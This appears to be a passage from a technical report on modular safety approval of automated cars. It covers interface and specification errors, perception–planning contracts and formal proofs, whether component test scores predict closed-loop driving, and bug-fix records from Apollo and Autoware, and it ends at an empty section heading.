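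Black and Koopman applied their method to a semi-autonomous car, installing monitors for the safety goals of the whole car and for the subgoals of its key subsystems. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the car's safety goals. In other cases the car violated a goal but the subsystem monitors detected nothing, so meeting the subgoals was not enough to meet the original goal. Monitoring at both levels also exposed some safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

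The result supports a moderate version of Leveson's objection. The subgoals caught real problems but were incomplete. One car and one set of subgoals cannot show that every set must have gaps, and a better set might have caught more. Rushby is more critical and thinks the method takes "an impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact.

Even a design with verified components can fail in two ways, according to Rushby. Its engineers may never have thought of a property that matters, or they may have overlooked an interaction. Suppose they prove that components $A$ and $B$ together deliver property $P$, and that $A$ and $C$ together deliver $Q$. It does not follow that all three deliver $P$:

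$$A \parallel B \vdash P \quad\text{and}\quad A \parallel C \vdash Q, \quad\text{but}\quad A \parallel B \parallel C \nvdash P$$

A new parking function might delay the planner's requests to the brakes. Rushby gives this kind of interference between components as the reason the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

### Errors in what the components are supposed to do

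Björn Klamann and Hermann Winner, who worked on the UNICARagil vehicles at TU Darmstadt, wanted modular safety approval, in which engineers approve components one by one and do not need to safety-test the assembled vehicle. Their paper *Comparing Different Levels of Technical Systems for a Modular Safety Approval* (2022) identifies obstacles to this using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to its possible causes.

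The unwanted event in Klamann and Winner's analysis is a component that has not been properly approved. Either its specified function, combined with those of the other components, does not meet the car's requirements, or the testers have not checked it sufficiently. They divide each of these into further causes, any one of which is enough to undermine the approval. Klamann and Winner then drew the architecture and a test bench, marked where each error could occur, and looked again at every part that had no mark. They derived seven rules from the errors they found.

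A car can fail because its design lacks a necessary function. At first, UNICARagil had no service to remove the offset between the planner's and the controller's position estimates, so the control error would have grown whenever the estimates differed. Testing the planner or the controller alone could not reveal the omission, and the missing service did not exist to be tested. Klamann and Winner point out that such a function may be needed only in particular scenarios, since otherwise its absence would be obvious.

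A function can also exist but have a wrong or incomplete specification. For example, a controller built for dry asphalt can meet all its requirements and still let the car leave its planned path on ice. The first rule addresses both errors: the components' functions must together satisfy every requirement on the car. Klamann and Winner admit that this seems trivial. In practice, engineers should be able to trace each requirement from the car down to the components and back, so that they can see what else a change affects.

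Interface descriptions can be inconsistent. In UNICARagil, two parts of the system used different definitions of the yaw angle, the direction the vehicle points when seen from above. For example, one component might measure it anticlockwise from east and another clockwise from north. They would report 90 and 0 degrees respectively for a car heading north, but both would report 45 degrees for a car heading north-east, so a test in that direction would not reveal the mismatch.

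The second rule therefore requires interface descriptions to cover meaning, timing, permitted errors and possible sequences of values, as well as format. The third rule requires the architecture to document all the conditions each component can be in, including degraded ones, so that the other teams can plan for them.

Components can also interfere through something they share. In Klamann and Winner's example, a faulty function floods the data network. Partitioning can prevent this, but only on channels that engineers know about. Rushby warns that components can still affect one another through the machine itself, as when a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank on Concorde. In a car, one computer might overheat the one next to it. The fourth rule calls for an analysis of such interference, but the analysis will miss any channel the engineers haven't listed.

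### Errors in how testers check a component

An otherwise good test of a component can be misleading if it replaces the neighbouring components with unrealistic models. How realistic the models must be depends on the test's purpose. A crude model of the tracker is enough to check whether the planner accepts the tracker's messages, but a test of how the planner drives needs a model that loses and regains track of pedestrians as the real tracker does.

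Klamann and Winner reject using the real tracker to test the planner for modular approval. Although this would make the test bench most realistic, a later change to the tracker could invalidate the planner's test, so the two approvals would no longer be separate. Under their fifth rule, designers should instead place the boundaries between components where testers can represent the other side well.

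The next error can occur when testers judge the result. They could check whether a planner has recognised a stop sign by comparing its list of traffic rules with the real ones, but a planner usually outputs only a trajectory. If the trajectory ends at the stop line, the planner may have recognised the sign or stopped for a pedestrian. Klamann and Winner found this gap when they reviewed the unmarked parts of their test-bench diagram. The sixth rule requires designers to choose interfaces that let testers judge a component's behaviour, and to define the measures and pass criteria before they finalise the architecture.

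Testers can also leave out tests that matter. Amersbach's method omits conditions that are assumed not to affect a component. In one example, the planner's tests don't distinguish a hedge from a wall, because the planner only needs to know that the car can't drive through either. Klamann and Winner object that a planner might also estimate whether a pedestrian could come through the obstacle, which is more likely with a hedge. A planner based on machine learning may infer what the obstacle is from other data, even if the interface doesn't identify it. Perception may also take longer to detect one than the other, which changes when the planner receives its input.

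Experts expected high lateral acceleration to challenge UNICARagil's trajectory controller, so the team simulated driving in circles of different sizes. The car deviated most from its path at the entrance to the circle, where it left a straight line. The important factor was yaw acceleration, the rate at which the car's turning speeds up or slows down, which the experts had not listed. Lateral acceleration had little influence on the deviations.

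The geometry explains why it was easy to miss. A car that drives at a constant speed of 10 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 20 metres has a lateral acceleration of

$$\frac{10^2}{20} = 5 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

A car driving in a circle at a steady 0.5 radians per second has zero yaw acceleration. If it takes half a second to enter the circle from a straight, its yaw acceleration averages 1 radian per second squared during the entry. The entry is therefore the most useful part of the test, and testers would lose that data if they discarded it as a warm-up.

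Dividing a scenario among components can also separate conditions that occur together. Klamann and Winner use spray from a wet road as an example. Spray reduces the perception component's range, so the planner reacts later and the controller must brake harder, but the water also reduces the tyres' grip. If a pedestrian becomes visible 18 metres ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h, braking at 7 metres per second squared stops the car in 13.8 metres, but braking at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road takes 19.3 metres. A controller could pass separate tests of late braking on dry asphalt and gentle braking on wet asphalt without being tested on late braking on wet asphalt, the combination that causes the collision.

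The seventh rule requires engineers to be able to trace the information they use between the component level and the whole car, in both directions. This would help the controller's testers find out that late braking and low grip have a common cause. They would not have learned about yaw acceleration this way, and discovered it by running the tests.

All the project examples come from one research effort, so they show that competent engineers make such errors but not how often. Klamann and Winner call their results a starting point and acknowledge that some of the rules cannot be checked directly. The third rule is the hardest to satisfy because it requires a complete list of conditions. The other errors arise largely because nobody has such a list.

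### Better descriptions of interfaces

Klamann (2024) turned parts of this analysis into a method in the doctoral thesis *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge*. Its main tool is S2I2, a semantic interface description that records what data means as well as its format. Engineers fill in a fixed set of attributes for the behaviour at each interface. Further attributes describe what in a component's surroundings influences it and how the component affects them.

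If every team had to record the zero direction and positive direction of rotation for each angle on a form, they would find the yaw-angle mismatch before anyone assembled the car. Klamann demonstrated on the UNICARagil vehicle that S2I2 avoids errors while engineers are still working on separate components. This is encouraging, but errors in the same project inspired the method, so an independent team would have to apply S2I2 to a different car to find out how many unfamiliar errors it catches.

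The fixed attributes remind engineers of questions they might forget, but not of factors that nobody thought to include. *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024), also from TU Darmstadt, acknowledges that it is hard to argue that methods based on expert knowledge cover everything. It proposes using data to help define the interfaces and draws on "design by contract", a programming method in which each component has written conditions for its inputs and outputs. The researchers tried this framework on a simulated vehicle in a restricted set of driving conditions.

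Data can correct an expert's list of important factors, but only if it covers the relevant situations and variables. For UNICARagil's controller, an analysis of many simulated drives might have linked large path deviations to yaw acceleration without an expert suggesting it first. The drives would have had to include sharp transitions into bends, and the recordings would have had to include yaw acceleration or the data needed to calculate it.

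### A small contract between perception and planning

A contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers usually verify that a component delivers one property if its surroundings deliver another, and then verify that the surroundings do so, as Rushby explains in *Composing Safe Systems*.

Consider a car driving at 50 km/h on a straight, dry street. Its developers agree on the following terms:

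- **Perception** measures the distance to every pedestrian in the car's lane within 30 metres, ten times per second. It delivers each measurement within 0.2 seconds and never overstates the distance by more than 0.5 metres.
- **Planning** assumes all this, and requests full braking as soon as a reported distance is below 19 metres.
- **Braking** slows the car by 7 metres per second squared from the moment of the request.

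The newest measurement available to the planner is never more than 0.3 seconds old, because up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next measurement and up to 0.2 seconds before it arrives. The car covers 4.2 metres in that time. If the newest reported distance is $\hat{d}$ and the pedestrian is not moving towards the car, the true distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \geq \hat{d} - 0.5 - 4.2$$

Until the planner brakes, $\hat{d}$ is at least 19 metres, so $d$ is at least 14.3. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it has at least half a metre to spare.

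Advocates of separate validation want this result. The perception team can replace its detector with a completely different one without retesting the planner or the brakes, because the conclusion still holds as long as the new detector meets the agreed numbers.

Now a pedestrian steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead. Perception reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds, the planner requests full braking at once, and the brakes respond perfectly, so every component has met its specification. But by then the car has only 5.8 metres left, and it hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h.

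The error is in the statement that $\hat{d}$ is at least 19 metres until the planner brakes. That is true only if the pedestrian was already in the lane when the car was 19 metres away. None of the teams wrote this assumption down, perhaps because each contract looks complete without it.

The developers could add the assumption that nobody enters the lane less than 19 metres ahead, but that is false on any street with parked cars. They could instead require perception to report people on the pavement and places where a person might be hidden, and require the planner to slow down near them. To stop for somebody who appears at a distance $D$, the car's speed $v$ has to satisfy

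$$0.3v + \frac{v^2}{14} \leq D$$

The limit is about 35 km/h for 10 metres and about 23 km/h for 5 metres. No useful speed is low enough to avoid hitting a person who steps out directly in front of the bumper, so the developers have to accept a small probability of a collision or exclude such cases from the goal.

### What a formal proof adds

A computer that checks proofs would have rejected the faulty step in that argument. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, show how such a proof could support the division of a safety goal among components. They write a mathematical specification for sensing, planning, actuation and the environment, then require that together these imply the goal:

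$$M_{\text{sense}} \land M_{\text{plan}} \land M_{\text{act}} \land M_{\text{environment}} \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg\text{collision}$$

The square means "always", so the conclusion is that the car never collides with a pedestrian. In the example, sensing may overstate the distance to a pedestrian by at most a fixed amount, and actuation may fall short of the requested braking by at most a fixed amount. Planning must request maximum braking whenever any other choice could later make it impossible to stop in time. The environment model limits how fast pedestrians move sideways.

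A proof covers every combination of values and timings within these limits, including a pedestrian stepping out at the worst moment. The design fails the check until the engineers change the planner or state an assumption that rules out that case. This makes it much harder to forget a premise. Krook and colleagues use deliberately simple models and assume that a proof exists for them, so their example shows how the argument is structured but does not verify a car. They call for case studies of complex systems.

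Real components sometimes violate their specifications, so the method also gives each one a share of the permitted failures. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once in 1,000 hours, and its developers accept one impact below 10 km/h in 100,000 hours. Components may then violate their specifications in at most 1 encounter in 100. The team might give half of this allowance to sensing and divide the rest between planning and actuation. Adding the shares is safe even if the components tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one fails is never higher than the sum of their separate chances. The method therefore does not need the assumption of independence that undermined the calculations for redundant sensors.

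For impacts above 40 km/h, Krook and colleagues use a stricter limit of one such impact per billion hours, which allows only one violation in a million encounters. This limit applies to all violations unless the team can show that most of them lead only to slow impacts. Even if perception were allowed all of those violations, showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit would take about 3 million encounters without a violation.

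Validating components separately still saves work. Testers can check much of the sensing specification on recorded data before the other components exist, and the recordings remain useful after those components change. Actuation, however, needs closed-loop tests because the car's response affects the next command.

Krook and colleagues' method assumes that its environment model is correct. They stress that somebody must validate the model for the roads the car will use, but they do not propose a way to do so. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) relies on a similar assumption about all the vehicles in traffic. It proposes allocating each vehicle a free space, calculated so that traffic as a whole obeys the rules and avoids collisions if every vehicle stays within its space. The proof does not cover a human driver who ignores the allocation.

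A proof also does not show whether two teams mean the same thing by a symbol. In the small contract, the perception team might measure $d$ from a lidar on the roof, 2 metres behind the front bumper, while the planning team assumes it is measured from the bumper. The checker accepts the proof because both specifications use the same symbol. In the worst case, the half metre to spare becomes a shortfall of 1.5 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. A semantic description such as S2I2 guards against this mistake better than a more powerful proof checker does.

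### Contracts move the problem into the specification

Contracts remove some of the errors in Klamann and Winner's fault tree. If engineers write them precisely, automatic checks can find many inconsistent interfaces, and a failed proof can reveal a missing function or an unstated assumption. But engineers have to divide the car's requirements among the components before they can write any contracts, and many of the errors arise in that step. Formalizing the rest of the specification does not correct an omitted hazard, an unknown channel of interference or a false belief about pedestrians. Most of the original problem therefore remains, because engineers still have to determine whether the specification is complete.

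Writing an assumption down still helps, because engineers can then examine it and monitor it on the road. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) recommends checking assumptions and guarantees while the car is running, especially when suppliers do not disclose how their components work. However, a monitor can detect a late message much more easily than an overlooked pedestrian, and the paper notes that standard monitoring methods are insufficient for the uncertain outputs of machine learning.

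Completeness is particularly hard to achieve on public roads. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, whether its software uses machine learning or conventional rules. The paper considers monitoring after release essential and, in severe cases, expects the developer to take the fleet off the road until it has corrected the problem. A contract makes this monitoring easier to do well. If cars record people entering the lane closer to the car than the contract assumes, the developer knows which proof no longer applies.

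Updates can also cause failures when one component has come to depend on behaviour outside another's contract. Suppose the old detector also reported people on the pavement, although its contract covered only the lane. The planning team programmed the planner to use these extra reports to slow the car early. A new detector stops reporting those people to save computing time, and it passes every test in its contract. The planner still meets its contract, but the car now approaches crowded kerbs at full speed.

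A team can look for such dependencies by testing the planner with the worst inputs its contract permits, not just the current detector's output. After their experience with Alice, Mitra and colleagues similarly recommend that designers write down everything a component's surroundings might do, then test the component against all of it. One requirement for Alice's controller was to keep the van within a metre of the planned path, whatever the planner and the brakes did. Under that requirement, the steering limit would have counted as a fault long before the van reached the intersection.

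## Do component test scores predict how well the car drives?

To approve a new pedestrian detector separately, a team needs a test result that indicates how the assembled car will drive. Most published tests of perception and prediction are open-loop, meaning they score a component's outputs on recorded drives. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect how the car drives and therefore what it encounters next. Several research groups have compared the two by putting components with different open-loop scores into the same simulated car.

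### What the common scores measure

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence value, and testers can choose how much confidence to require.

- **Average precision** combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds, into one number between 0 and 1. Its mean over classes such as cars and cyclists is called mAP.
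- **The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS)**, named after a public dataset, gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the detector measures the position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds.
- **Displacement error** is the average distance between the positions that a predictor forecasts for a road user and the positions that the road user actually reached.

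Suppose a test contains ten cars and ten cyclists, and two detectors make no false detections. Detector A misses a car parked 80 metres away, and detector B misses a cyclist 15 metres ahead. Each finds nine out of ten objects in one class and all ten in the other, so both have an mAP of 0.95. At 50 km/h, the automated car needs 13.8 metres to stop. Detector A has almost five seconds to find the parked car before the automated car must brake, while detector B has less than a tenth of a second to find the cyclist.

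### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that detection metrics may be only weakly related to planning, but the most direct test found a much stronger relation. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors in turn into a full driving stack in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and left everything else unchanged. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. The researchers then calculated how closely each metric tracked the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for crashes and traffic violations.

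| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's final point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The metrics in the last two rows compare the path the planner chose using the detector's output with the path it would have chosen using the true objects. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Calculating the metrics took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the simulated driving.

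These results are encouraging for separate testing, but several features of the experiment probably make the correlations higher than a carmaker would see. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, included to increase the variety. Predicting which of two detectors will make the car drive better is easier when one is clearly worse, but a carmaker usually has to compare a good detector with a slightly different one. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the metrics from the same drives whose outcomes they wanted to predict. A component test on a fixed set of recordings would not include situations caused by the new detector's own mistakes.

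The stack also received the correct lane and traffic-light states from the simulator, and it used only one planner. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that a different planner might rely on other properties of the detections. The study compared only 16 detectors, so the small advantage of NDS over average precision could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

A metric could take account of danger by asking how much each perception error changes what the car would do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will drive, given the map and the objects around it. They ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compared the two sets of probabilities for the car's future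 position $x$:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\,\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the sum runs over the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores zero. When the researchers deleted five vehicles at a time from each scene, NDS stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles they chose, while PKL became worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast. A leading detector's worst mistake, as measured by PKL, was a false detection that made a truck directly ahead seem to be reversing, so the planning network predicted that the car would stop.

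Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which NDS rated one set of errors as more dangerous and PKL rated another, and asked people on a crowdsourcing website to choose between the two. Of the 730 responses, 79 percent matched PKL. This supports the intuition behind PKL, but the judges were not experts, the errors were artificial and nobody drove the car. Some comments suggest that judges mistook a detection error for an actual collision.

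In the later CARLA experiment, the two planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than ordinary average precision. The experiment did not test PKL itself, so the results don't directly conflict. Its planner-based scores measured only the distance between two paths. A path that stops two metres too early and one that stops two metres too late are equally far from the correct path, although only the late stop is likely to cause a collision.

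*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each perception error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision as a result. It distinguishes missed objects, which can lead to emergency braking, from false detections, which can make the car brake unnecessarily. Testers can calculate these scores without a complete control stack, which makes them attractive for testing perception separately.

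### Errors that average precision hides

The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, gave a planner the true position of every object in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, and then added one kind of error at a time. The position errors in this table affect only objects within 20 metres:

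| Error | mAP | Closed-loop score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects 0.6 metres too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |
| Objects 0.6 metres too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Headings wrong by 45 degrees | 100 | 0.654 |
| Results half a second late | 100 | 0.898 |

With a detector that placed objects too close, the car drove slightly better than with perfect perception, because it kept a larger distance from them. A second detector, which placed objects too far away, made the car drive much worse even though its mAP was practically the same. The previous section's small contract between perception and planning allows perception to overstate a distance by at most 0.5 metres. Only the second detector would violate that limit, so checking a one-sided limit can reveal a danger that mAP misses.

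Tanaka and colleagues propose a planning-aware version of average precision that penalizes overstated distances. It gives the two detectors scores of 76.6 and 24.7, which is consistent with the difference in driving. But it also falls to 25.0 when distances are overstated by 0.6 metres only for objects more than 20 metres away, even though the closed-loop score barely changes, at 0.925. The metric therefore ranks the two detectors correctly but penalizes errors far from the car too heavily.

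They also propose a latency-aware version, which compares each detection with the object's position when the computation finishes. A detector using both camera and lidar data had a higher mAP than one using lidar alone, 68.4 against 64.3. But it took 119 milliseconds instead of 80, so its latency-aware score was lower, 49.2 against 53.6. When the researchers used faster software on the same graphics card, the detector with the camera was ahead again. A team therefore cannot tell which detector is better for its car without knowing which computer and software will run it.

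A component that improves accuracy can still make the car drive worse if it adds too much delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) tested jointly trained driving systems with single components removed. Removing a component that estimates which areas are occupied raised the closed-loop score by 17 percent, because the reduction in delay outweighed the loss of accuracy. Removing the component that predicts other road users' motion made the car drive worse.

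Sharper images also stop helping at some point. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested on three datasets whether one braking controller braked when it should, using camera images of different sizes. A combined score for missed and unnecessary braking improved from 57.8 to 61.4 when the image width increased from 512 to 640 pixels, but was only 61.6 at full resolution, with about eight times as many pixels.

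### Better predictions do not always make a better driver

On one public prediction leaderboard, less than 15 centimetres of error separates the top 100 entries. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested whether such differences affect driving. They connected several predictors to two planners in nuPlan and ran 50 scenes in which the car had to interact with other road users, such as merges and pedestrian crossings.

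The simpler planner considers only the most probable path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several possible paths and delays its choice between them. This table gives the results for some of the predictors:

| Predictor | Displacement error (metres) | Score with simple planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
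| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Extrapolation of current motion | 2.23–3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Wayformer had the lowest error of the real predictors but did not produce the best driving score with either planner. MTR-Mini has 86 percent fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, yet the contingency planner drove better with it than with MTR. The crudest predictor ignores the road and extends each road user's current motion. With the simple planner, it matched the overall scores of both versions of MTR but had the most collisions. With the contingency planner, it came last.

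The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner scored no higher than the contingency planner did with the crudest predictor.

One reason is that displacement error doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one moment to the next. If a predictor keeps changing its forecast about whether a car will turn, the simple planner keeps changing its plan. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the predictor Autobot and its smaller version had by far the least stable forecasts, and both also had the lowest scores with the simple planner. The contingency planner was much less sensitive to these changes.

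The sample was small: with the contingency planner, MTR's collision rate of 8 percent represents four collisions, and MTR-Mini's 2 percent represents one. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the smaller predictor is better, but stronger evidence that a small improvement in displacement error is a poor reason to expect safer driving when nothing is known about the planner.

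### Open-loop tests of whole planners

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also compared open-loop and closed-loop results for planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using published results for eight systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan on recorded data, while Bench2Drive has the system drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The study is more relevant to open-loop testing than to component testing because it evaluates whole planners, most of them end-to-end.

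NAVSIM's score takes safety into account:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC drops if the plan causes a collision, and DAC drops if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress. The systems' rankings by this score and by closed-loop driving score had a correlation of 0.90, but some systems changed places. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision and drivable-area results in NAVSIM and ranked third overall there, but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving.

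Displacement error, here the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, did not predict closed-loop driving performance. The correlation across seven systems was −0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. These results came from a version of the closed-loop test that penalizes slow driving more heavily, so the two correlations are not strictly comparable.

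The figure of 0.90 is also less informative about safety than it looks. The best single predictor of closed-loop driving scores was progress, at 0.83, while the collision term reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with driving scores. Closed-loop scores also combine safety with reaching the destination, so a metric can predict them well by measuring progress.

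Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found a case in which improving the open-loop score made driving more dangerous. They further trained a released planner that works directly from camera images, partly by rewarding a high open-loop score. That score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in 90 simulated four-second events, the share the planner completed successfully fell from 82.2 to 78.1 percent, and the collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent.

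The cause was a small error that repeated. The start of each new plan was about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. The car followed each plan for only half a second before making another, and the next plan started from the higher speed. If nothing slowed it down, seven plans could add

$$7 \times 0.7 = 4.9 \text{ metres per second,}$$

or almost 18 km/h. The open-loop score could hardly detect this, because it judged each plan once and over its whole length. When the researchers made the start of a human driver's path 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

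On a second set of events, based on NAVSIM, however, the same training improved both the open-loop score and the driving. A team with only the open-loop scores could not have distinguished the two cases.

### What a valid component score would need

The score has to give more weight to errors that would change what the car does. Pham and colleagues have a direct way to find them: they place an imaginary object at each possible position and check whether the planner's action changes. If $S$ is the scene and $\pi(S)$ the planner's action, the positions that matter are

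$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

where $o_x$ is an imaginary object at $x$. They use this to decide where a moving car should examine the image more closely, but testers could also use it to count only the missed objects that matter. In the earlier example, the cyclist 15 metres ahead would be in $Z$, and the parked car 80 metres away would probably not be.

For a simple braking controller, $Z$ is a corridor in front of the car that changes with speed and path. When Pham and colleagues used the corridor for straight driving with a controller that follows curves, they reproduced the correct action less often than with that controller's own corridor. A new planner can therefore change which detection errors are dangerous, so a detector that passed with the old planner may fail with the new one even if its code is unchanged.

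This weakens the case for fully separate approval, but much of the saving remains. If the team has stored the detector's outputs on its recordings, it can recalculate the score for the new planner in minutes without collecting new data. Testing a planner in a closed loop can also take less computation than it seems. Zhu and colleagues updated only the car's own speed and position after each plan and kept the recorded images. Training the planner this way raised its success rate to 95.2 percent, about as high as training with newly generated images, and took a nineteenth of the computation. The method works for a few seconds, until the simulated car has moved too far from where the camera was.

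The test conditions also have to match the car. Zhu and colleagues moved a released detector to a vehicle with five cameras, and even with the correct calibration its average precision for vehicles was only 0.041. Correcting for the new cameras' geometry and frame rate raised it to 0.420 without retraining. Tests of motion predictors need equally realistic inputs, but according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks often use object tracks cleaned of the gaps and errors that real perception produces.

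Somebody also has to validate the score itself. A convincing experiment would compare scores from one set of recordings with collisions on different routes, using several planners and detectors of nearly equal quality. Even then, a correlation would only help a team rank detectors. To approve one, the team needs an absolute limit, such as the share of pedestrians inside the stopping corridor that the detector may miss, and must derive it from the safety goal for the whole car.

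A contract can provide such limits without tying the detector to one planner, as long as every planner works safely with any input the contract allows. The results with shifted objects suggest some terms for a detection contract, including a strict limit on overstated distances and another on delay. The terms of a prediction contract are much less clear. A limit on displacement error would favour MTR over MTR-Mini, although the smaller MTR-Mini scored at least as well with both planners.

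## What do bug records of open-source driving software show?

Researchers add uniform errors to simulations, such as shifting every object by 0.6 metres or delaying every result by half a second. Programmers' mistakes are less regular, and the open-source stacks Apollo and Autoware keep public records of them. When a developer fixes a fault, anyone can read the changed code and often a discussion of what went wrong. These records give some idea of how many faults lie inside components and how many lie between them.

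### Sorting 1,331 repairs

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sorted 1,331 repairs that developers had made by November 2023, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. They searched about 15,100 accepted code changes for words such as "fix", "bug" and "incorrect", and kept only those that changed a single file. Two researchers who had contributed to both projects labelled each repair separately, then discussed any differences. Among other things, they recorded what the repair did, using 27 categories. These five matter most here:

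| What the repair did | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Improved path or speed planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Corrected the flow of data | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Changed configuration or environment settings | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Improved how modules fit and work together | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Made interfaces more consistent | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

One repair can have several labels, and the percentages must be shares of labels, not of repairs. Chen and colleagues count 330 data-flow corrections, which is 25 percent of the 1,331 repairs but 13.6 percent of the about 2,400 labels. By the same arithmetic, about 160 labels are for module integration. If no repair has that label twice, about 12 percent of repairs changed how modules work together.

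Chen and colleagues link Apollo's higher integration share to the wide range of hardware and software it connects to. Part of the gap exists because Autoware has many planning repairs, which lower its other shares. Excluding planning repairs from both projects, Apollo's integration share would still be about twice Autoware's (13.7 percent versus 6.3 percent).

### Why the shares do not add up to "interface faults"

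Module integration, data flow and configuration together make up 27.4 percent of the labels, but this figure does not measure the share of faults that occur between components. The data-flow category covers data passed from one function to another, and both functions may belong to the same component, such as the planner. A configuration repair may correct a threshold in a single detector. A repair with two of these labels would also count twice.

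The total would also leave out some interface faults. In one case, Autoware was supposed to discard perception signals that were too old, but it kept them and discarded signals from another source. Chen and colleagues classify the one-line repair as an improvement in adapting to the environment, although the fault was in the handling of late messages. A component test could have found this fault by sending one message late, so finding an interface fault doesn't always require testing the whole car.

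The counts also depend on where researchers draw the module boundaries. Planning has about 50 sub-modules in each project, but the study treats it as one module. If the sub-module that chooses a path and the one that sets the speed use different stopping points, the study counts that as a planning fault. The same mismatch would be an integration failure in a design that made them separate components.

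### What the single-file rule leaves out

Chen and colleagues excluded repairs that changed several files because one large change can mix many unrelated repairs. This makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out many faults between components. For example, to fix the earlier mismatch between the roof lidar and the front bumper, the teams might change the message description, the detector and the planner. That repair would be excluded because it changes at least three files.

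*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven ROS-based systems. In that study, failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

Their own work on Volvo's driverless haulage trucks includes an example. A truck was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp, which represented a drop-off, but in some runs it drove onto the ramp. The truck searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed. When it briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the truck's model of its surroundings. The person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. Engineers instead added a margin so that a brief overshoot would no longer turn the search off.

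A test of the speed control might have accepted such a small overshoot, and the terrain search would have passed a test at low speed. Researchers who classified the fault by where engineers repaired it would probably attribute it to the terrain search alone. Another of the 12 incidents needed changes to 17 files, so the single-file rule would have excluded it. Seegers and colleagues chose the incidents for variety, so the sample cannot show how common either kind of incident is.

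### The earlier count

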